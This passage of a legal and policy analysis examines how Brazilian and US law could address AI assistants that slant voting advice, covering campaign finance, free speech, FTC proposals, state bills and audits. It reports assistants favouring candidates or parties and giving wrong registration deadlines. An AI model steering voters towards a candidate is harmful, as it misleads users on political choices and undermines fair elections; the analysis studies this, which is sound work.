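Until then, the judges have wide discretion. If every assistant sometimes breaks the rule, the court can choose which company to pursue. It has suspended whole platforms before, and suspending a popular assistant shortly before an election would cut off many voters who rely on it for ordinary facts. Michelotti and Dourado worry that a small group of judges with limited technical expertise has become the country's AI regulator by default, while a general AI bill is stuck in Congress.

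The court is more independent than a ministry would be, but its members have political ties. Brazil's president appoints two of the seven from lists drawn up by the Supreme Court, and President Lula was a candidate in 2026. By July, Nunes Marques was the court's president and André Mendonça its vice-president, according to the TSE (2026). Jair Bolsonaro, whose son was running against Lula, had appointed both men to the Supreme Court. These ties don't show that the judges favoured anyone, but a voter who distrusts OpenAI because its president funds campaigns has a similar reason to ask who decides whether an assistant has favoured a candidate.

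## What can United States law reach?

No US federal law specifically forbids a developer from tilting its AI assistant towards a candidate. If the developer arranged the tilt with the candidate's campaign, it would probably be making an illegal contribution. If it acted alone, it would probably break no election law, and it could argue that the First Amendment protects the assistant's answers as free speech. Regulators have a better chance of punishing a developer for lying about a tilt than for the tilt itself.

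### Campaign finance

Suppose a developer sets its assistant to favour one candidate for Congress. Federal law bars companies from giving money or "anything of value" to candidates for federal office. Free advertising counts as a contribution in kind, and favourable answers to thousands of voters could in principle count too. But help is a contribution only if the company gives it "for the purpose of influencing" an election.

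In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed companies to spend unlimited sums supporting or opposing candidates, provided they do so independently. Spending is not independent if the company coordinates it with the campaign, for example by acting at its request. If a candidate's campaign manager asked a developer to tilt its AI's advice in the candidate's favor and the developer agreed, the tilt would very likely be an illegal contribution, but it would be legal if the developer's chief executive came up with the idea on his own.

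The developer might still have to report its spending. The duty applies once it spends $250 in a year, for a given election, on messages that expressly urge people to vote for or against a candidate. If each answer cost one cent, 25,000 answers that said "Vote for Adams" would reach that threshold. An answer that gave six accurate facts in favour of Adams and one in favour of Brown would probably not count towards it, however many voters read it.

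Newspapers can endorse a candidate without reporting it to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, because the law exempts news stories, commentary and editorials published by press outlets that no party or candidate controls. The FEC has applied this exemption to some websites. An AI developer might claim it because its assistant writes about the news, but the assistant also does work that press outlets don't, such as writing homework and computer code. The FEC doesn't seem to have decided whether a chatbot can be a press outlet.

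### The Gmail complaint

The nearest precedent for a slanted assistant is a dispute about Gmail's spam filter. Researchers at North Carolina State University signed up 102 new email accounts for messages from 2020 election candidates. In accounts where the researchers left the mail untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam, compared with 8.2% of Democratic ones. Three Republican committees complained that Google had made illegal in-kind contributions to Joe Biden and other Democrats.

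The FEC (2023) dismissed the complaint by a vote of 6–0, according to its case record, *MUR #7991*. The commissioners were willing to assume the study was sound, and noted that Google had not specifically explained the gap. But Google said it ran the filter to protect its users and its brand, and the FEC found this credible. Under FEC rules, an action with a genuine commercial purpose isn't a contribution, even if a candidate benefits. The FEC had reasoned the same way about Twitter's labels on claims of fraud in 2020, and about the distributors of *Fahrenheit 9/11*, a film attacking George W. Bush.

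Developers could defend most of their defaults on similar commercial grounds. Refusals avoid bad publicity, and answers that lean towards the user's own party may keep subscribers. GPT-6.1 Sol's 97% preference for Democrats in Convovo's forced-choice test is a bigger gap than Gmail's, but it also shows only a difference in treatment. To prove purpose, a complainant would need something like internal messages. The FEC would also need four votes to open an investigation, and no more than three of its six members may belong to the same party.

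Federal contribution limits generally don't apply to races for mayor or county judge, where AI assistants may influence voters most. State law covers those races, and some states let companies give directly to candidates. Foreign companies, however, may not spend money to influence American elections at any level. If a foreign developer such as DeepSeek deliberately tilted its assistant's advice toward a candidate, that could therefore be illegal even if the company never contacted a campaign, though someone would still have to prove that it meant to influence the election.

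### Is an assistant's answer protected speech?

In 1972, the *Miami Herald* attacked Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, and he invoked a state law to demand space for a reply. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). The justices discussed at length the complaint that most cities had only one newspaper, but they held that the government may not tell editors what to print.

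Broadcasters have less freedom. In *Red Lion* (1969), the court upheld the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover public issues and give opposing views a fair hearing. It reasoned that there were too few radio frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government could attach conditions to a licence. An AI assistant doesn't use up a frequency, and the court has declined to extend this reasoning to the internet. The argument that a few companies dominate the market would probably not help either, since it failed in *Tornillo*.

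The most recent of the main cases, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited large social networks' ability to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve a better balance of views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the same would hold if a company left the decisions to an AI, because a person might not have made the expressive choice.

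Like a newspaper, an assistant writes its own text, but nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's answer before the voter does. No appeals court has decided whether such text is speech. The best-known ruling came in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose teenage son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. On 21 May 2025, the judge found that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

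That ruling was narrow. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that the judge declined to settle the question at that stage, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. The case settled in January 2026, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*, so no higher court will review the ruling.

The same article describes a May 2025 decision that points the other way. ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler, and he sued OpenAI. A Georgia judge rejected his claim by applying ordinary defamation law, including a First Amendment standard that makes it hard for public figures to win. She treated the output much like a publisher's words. A newer case against OpenAI, over a shooting at a university, was still at an early stage when the Columbia Journalism Review covered it.

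Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives a reason in a comment to regulators, pointing out that developers can't complete post-training without making choices that reflect human values (EFF 2026). This is a good argument for protecting Anthropic's decision to train Claude not to volunteer opinions, but a weaker one for protecting Gemini's tendency to recommend the AfD, which Google probably never chose. Voters may still have a right to receive an answer even if nobody chose its slant.

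Evidence that a developer meant its AI to favour a candidate, such as an email saying "make it favour Adams", would help prove an electoral purpose under campaign finance law. It would also help the developer argue under free speech law that the answers are its own political speech.

### Which rules could survive?

The verdicts below are predictions from these cases, because courts have not yet tested such rules on AI voting advice.

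| Rule | Would it survive a free-speech challenge? | What would it catch? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to treat candidates evenly | Probably not | Any slant a regulator could measure |
| Ban on recommending candidates | Probably not | Named choices, but not framing |
| Notice that an answer comes from AI | Probably | No slant |
| Publication of system prompts | Uncertain | Tilts written into the instructions |
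| Outside audits with published results | Probably, if no penalty depends on the score | Patterns across many answers |
| Penalties for false claims of neutrality | Probably, if the claim is specific | Tilts that break a promise |
| Ban on deliberate lies about how to vote | Probably | False dates and places, but not slant |

A ban like Brazil's would restrict speech because of its subject, and courts rarely uphold such restrictions on political speech. A state could argue that voters need protection from a private adviser whose reasons they can't inspect. The state would then have to explain why newspapers and unions may still tell people whom to vote for.

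Disclosure rules have a better record in court. Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld rules that made political spenders identify themselves. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social networks to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to publish a system prompt might survive because the prompt is an existing document, but a requirement to explain how a model treats conservative opinions may not, because it looks much more like the California reporting rule.

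#### Promises of neutrality

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed using its authority over deceptive business practices against slanted AI. Its draft policy covers companies that steer a system towards "unexpected objectives" without telling users, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* (2026) gives the example of a company that promises neutrality but deliberately directs its chatbot towards liberal views. No final version of the policy seems to have appeared.

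Consumer law could catch a developer that secretly favoured Adams if the developer's promises were specific enough. In 2020, a federal appeals court dismissed a conservative publisher's false-advertising claim against YouTube, partly because the site's general statements about free expression were opinions that nobody could prove false. A claim based on "We aim to be objective" might fail for the same reason. OpenAI's promise never to use ChatGPT's system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity is easier to check against a document. Consumer law may also not cover the conduct at issue. TechRadar's *Republican National Committee loses legal claim* reports that a federal judge dismissed the Republicans' separate lawsuit over Gmail because California's unfair competition law didn't cover the alleged conduct.

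The FTC also takes a very broad view of steering, which includes setting up a system to avoid controversial topics or limit legal risk, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026). An assistant that declines to recommend a candidate arguably does both. Users can see the refusal, which should count in the company's favour, but the FTC wants disclosures that "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible".

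EFF objects that the proposal treats an AI system like a measuring instrument whose calibration someone can check. That comparison works when the question is about a registration deadline, but not when it is whether Adams or Brown would make a better congressman.

#### False voting information

The Supreme Court said in 2018 that it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages intended to mislead people about how to vote. Such a prohibition is difficult to apply to AI assistants because it depends on intent. In a researchers' test, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were too late, but nothing suggested that Anthropic meant to keep anyone from voting.

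A narrower rule could require assistants to link to the state's election website whenever someone asks how to vote. States United found in early 2026 that ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 88.2% of its answers about polling places, but in only 33.6% of its answers to other election questions. This rule should be among the easiest to defend in court, because it would only require a plain fact about where to find official information. It would not fix omissions in the answer itself. In the same study, ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, although the researchers found no factual errors.

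#### Section 230

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over content that someone else provides. It probably doesn't protect an AI assistant's own answers, because the developer's system created the text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a hearing in 2023, but the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on it. Links and passages copied from other sites might still be protected. The question hardly matters for slanted advice, because a voter has no obvious legal claim for Section 230 to block.

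### State laws and bills on chatbots

Most state laws about AI and elections deal with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists them state by state. Despite its broader title, the Vermont General Assembly's bill *An act relating to artificial intelligence and elections* (2026) also concerns deceptive media and labels on campaign advertisements. None of these measures would apply to an accurate but one-sided comparison of two candidates.

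California law comes somewhat closer. Since 2019, it has prohibited using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about whether it is a bot. This could apply to a campaign's bot that poses as a volunteer, but ChatGPT's users know they are talking to a bot.

A New Jersey bill, A4729, would require chatbots that inform voters to state clearly, before giving the information, that it comes from generative AI. O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026) explains that the bill covers voting rules as well as candidates' records, positions and qualifications, down to school board races. The penalty would be $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for each later one. By 11 May, the date of the last action listed in Legilist's *A 4729* (2026), the bill had reached the Assembly's Appropriations Committee.

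The bill applies to chatbots that create content "for the purpose of" informing voters, so a developer could argue that a general assistant does not have that purpose. The notice would be most useful on a county's or a campaign's chatbot, where people may not realise that software is writing to them. The notice would probably not reduce the effect of slant, since a simple label had little effect in the British experiment on chatbot transparency.

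New York legislators have considered making companies liable when their chatbots give misleading or incorrect information on any subject. PolicyRisk's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information* (2025) shows that the bill advanced in the Senate in 2025 but went back to committee in January 2026. A voter who missed a deadline because of a chatbot might have a claim under such a law, though damages for a lost vote would be hard to calculate.

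Other chatbot bills have different aims. The tracker by Gluck and Fryc at the Future of Privacy Forum has a category for disclaimers on legal, financial and medical advice, but the category doesn't cover voting advice.

The FTC's proposal could also discourage states from going further. It follows an executive order that required the agency to explain when federal law overrides state laws requiring changes to AI's "truthful outputs", according to Arnold & Porter (2026). The FTC (2026) singles out Colorado's AI law, saying it appears to coerce companies into altering answers for ideological ends. New Jersey's notice wouldn't change the answers, so it should be less likely to be overridden than a state law requiring balanced answers. Courts would decide whether federal law overrides a state law, because a policy statement can't do so by itself.

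### When officials want different answers

Laws against slant also give officials a way to demand answers they prefer. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about one prompt, "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." Chatbots had put Donald Trump last, according to JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*.

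Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey treated chatbots' ranking of presidents as consumer fraud. In letters quoted by the libertarian magazine Reason, he asked whether the companies had trained chatbots to distort history "while advertising themselves to be neutral". His office said the ranking contradicted "objective historical facts". But a ranking of presidents depends on how much weight each act deserves, so it is a poor test of whether a company lied. No penalty seems to have followed.

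Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* discusses Bailey's letters alongside an inquiry by Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman. Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI products. Bailey was also pressing companies, in his case over what their products wrote about a president.

The FTC's proposal and the federal rules on buying "woke AI" raise the same concern on a national scale. Opponents called the FTC's proposal unconstitutional regulation of speech, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI 'Ideological Bias' Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026). The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* (2026) objects that the Trump administration would decide what counts as ideological just as voters are starting to consult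 chatbots. It compares the campaign to coaches complaining to referees in the hope of friendlier calls later. The article is an opinion piece by a critic of the administration, but the concern would apply to any party in power.

Free-speech groups worry most about what officials could do if courts held that chatbot output isn't speech. EFF (2025) warns that the government could then ban chatbots that criticise the administration. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025) makes a similar argument in a brief supporting an appeal in the Garcia case, and adds that private plaintiffs who dislike certain ideas could use lawsuits to make developers remove them. Denying protection to chatbot output in order to control developers would therefore give a lot of power to whoever holds office.

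Companies have some defence against threats from officials. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private firms into suppressing views the officials dislike. In 2025, an appeals court upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from demanding records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting. But a developer has to sue to get this protection, and it may find it cheaper to retrain the model quietly. Voters would then never learn why the answers changed.

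### Proposals for voting advice

Erikson, who thinks Brazil's ban went too far, makes one of the few proposals specifically about chatbot voting advice. She addresses governments in general and wants three things:

- political advertisements in chatbots that show users when and how someone targeted them
- written company policies on elections and voting advice, including measures against bias and errors
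- independent audits of the advice and of the company's policies

The advertising rule is the easiest to fit into American law, which already requires many political advertisements to name their sponsors. It would do little for now, because OpenAI bans political advertisements in ChatGPT. Erikson notes that the EU's stricter rules led the major platforms to stop carrying political advertising there.

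Requiring a written policy would mainly affect companies such as xAI, which had no clear election policy in June. It would also give the FTC and state attorneys general specific promises to enforce. The law should leave the content of the policy to the company, because penalizing companies for failing to limit bias would come close to imposing the duty of balance that courts would probably reject. A company could therefore comply by publishing a policy that promises almost nothing.

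Audits are the most useful of the three because they can reveal slant that nobody intended. In the Dutch data protection authority's second test, before the municipal elections of March 2026, chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. No American law would forbid that, but local parties and voters would want to know about it.

The audit's value depends heavily on who runs it. Erikson suggests that it be run by a politically independent agency, by universities or civil society groups with funding and data access, or by auditors that the companies hire. An agency could come under pressure from the White House. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that the commission's final AI policy should advance one of President Trump's goals. Auditors chosen by OpenAI would have a reason to please the company.

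Universities seem the best choice to run the audits, especially if several teams use different definitions of neutrality and publish all their questions and the assistants' answers. They would need access to the consumer apps as well as the API, and a legal guarantee that developers won't sue them or close their accounts. Congress or a state could provide both without dictating any assistant's output. The audits would have to cover local races too, where a developer has little commercial reason to look for mistakes and a losing candidate may not know what the assistant told voters.
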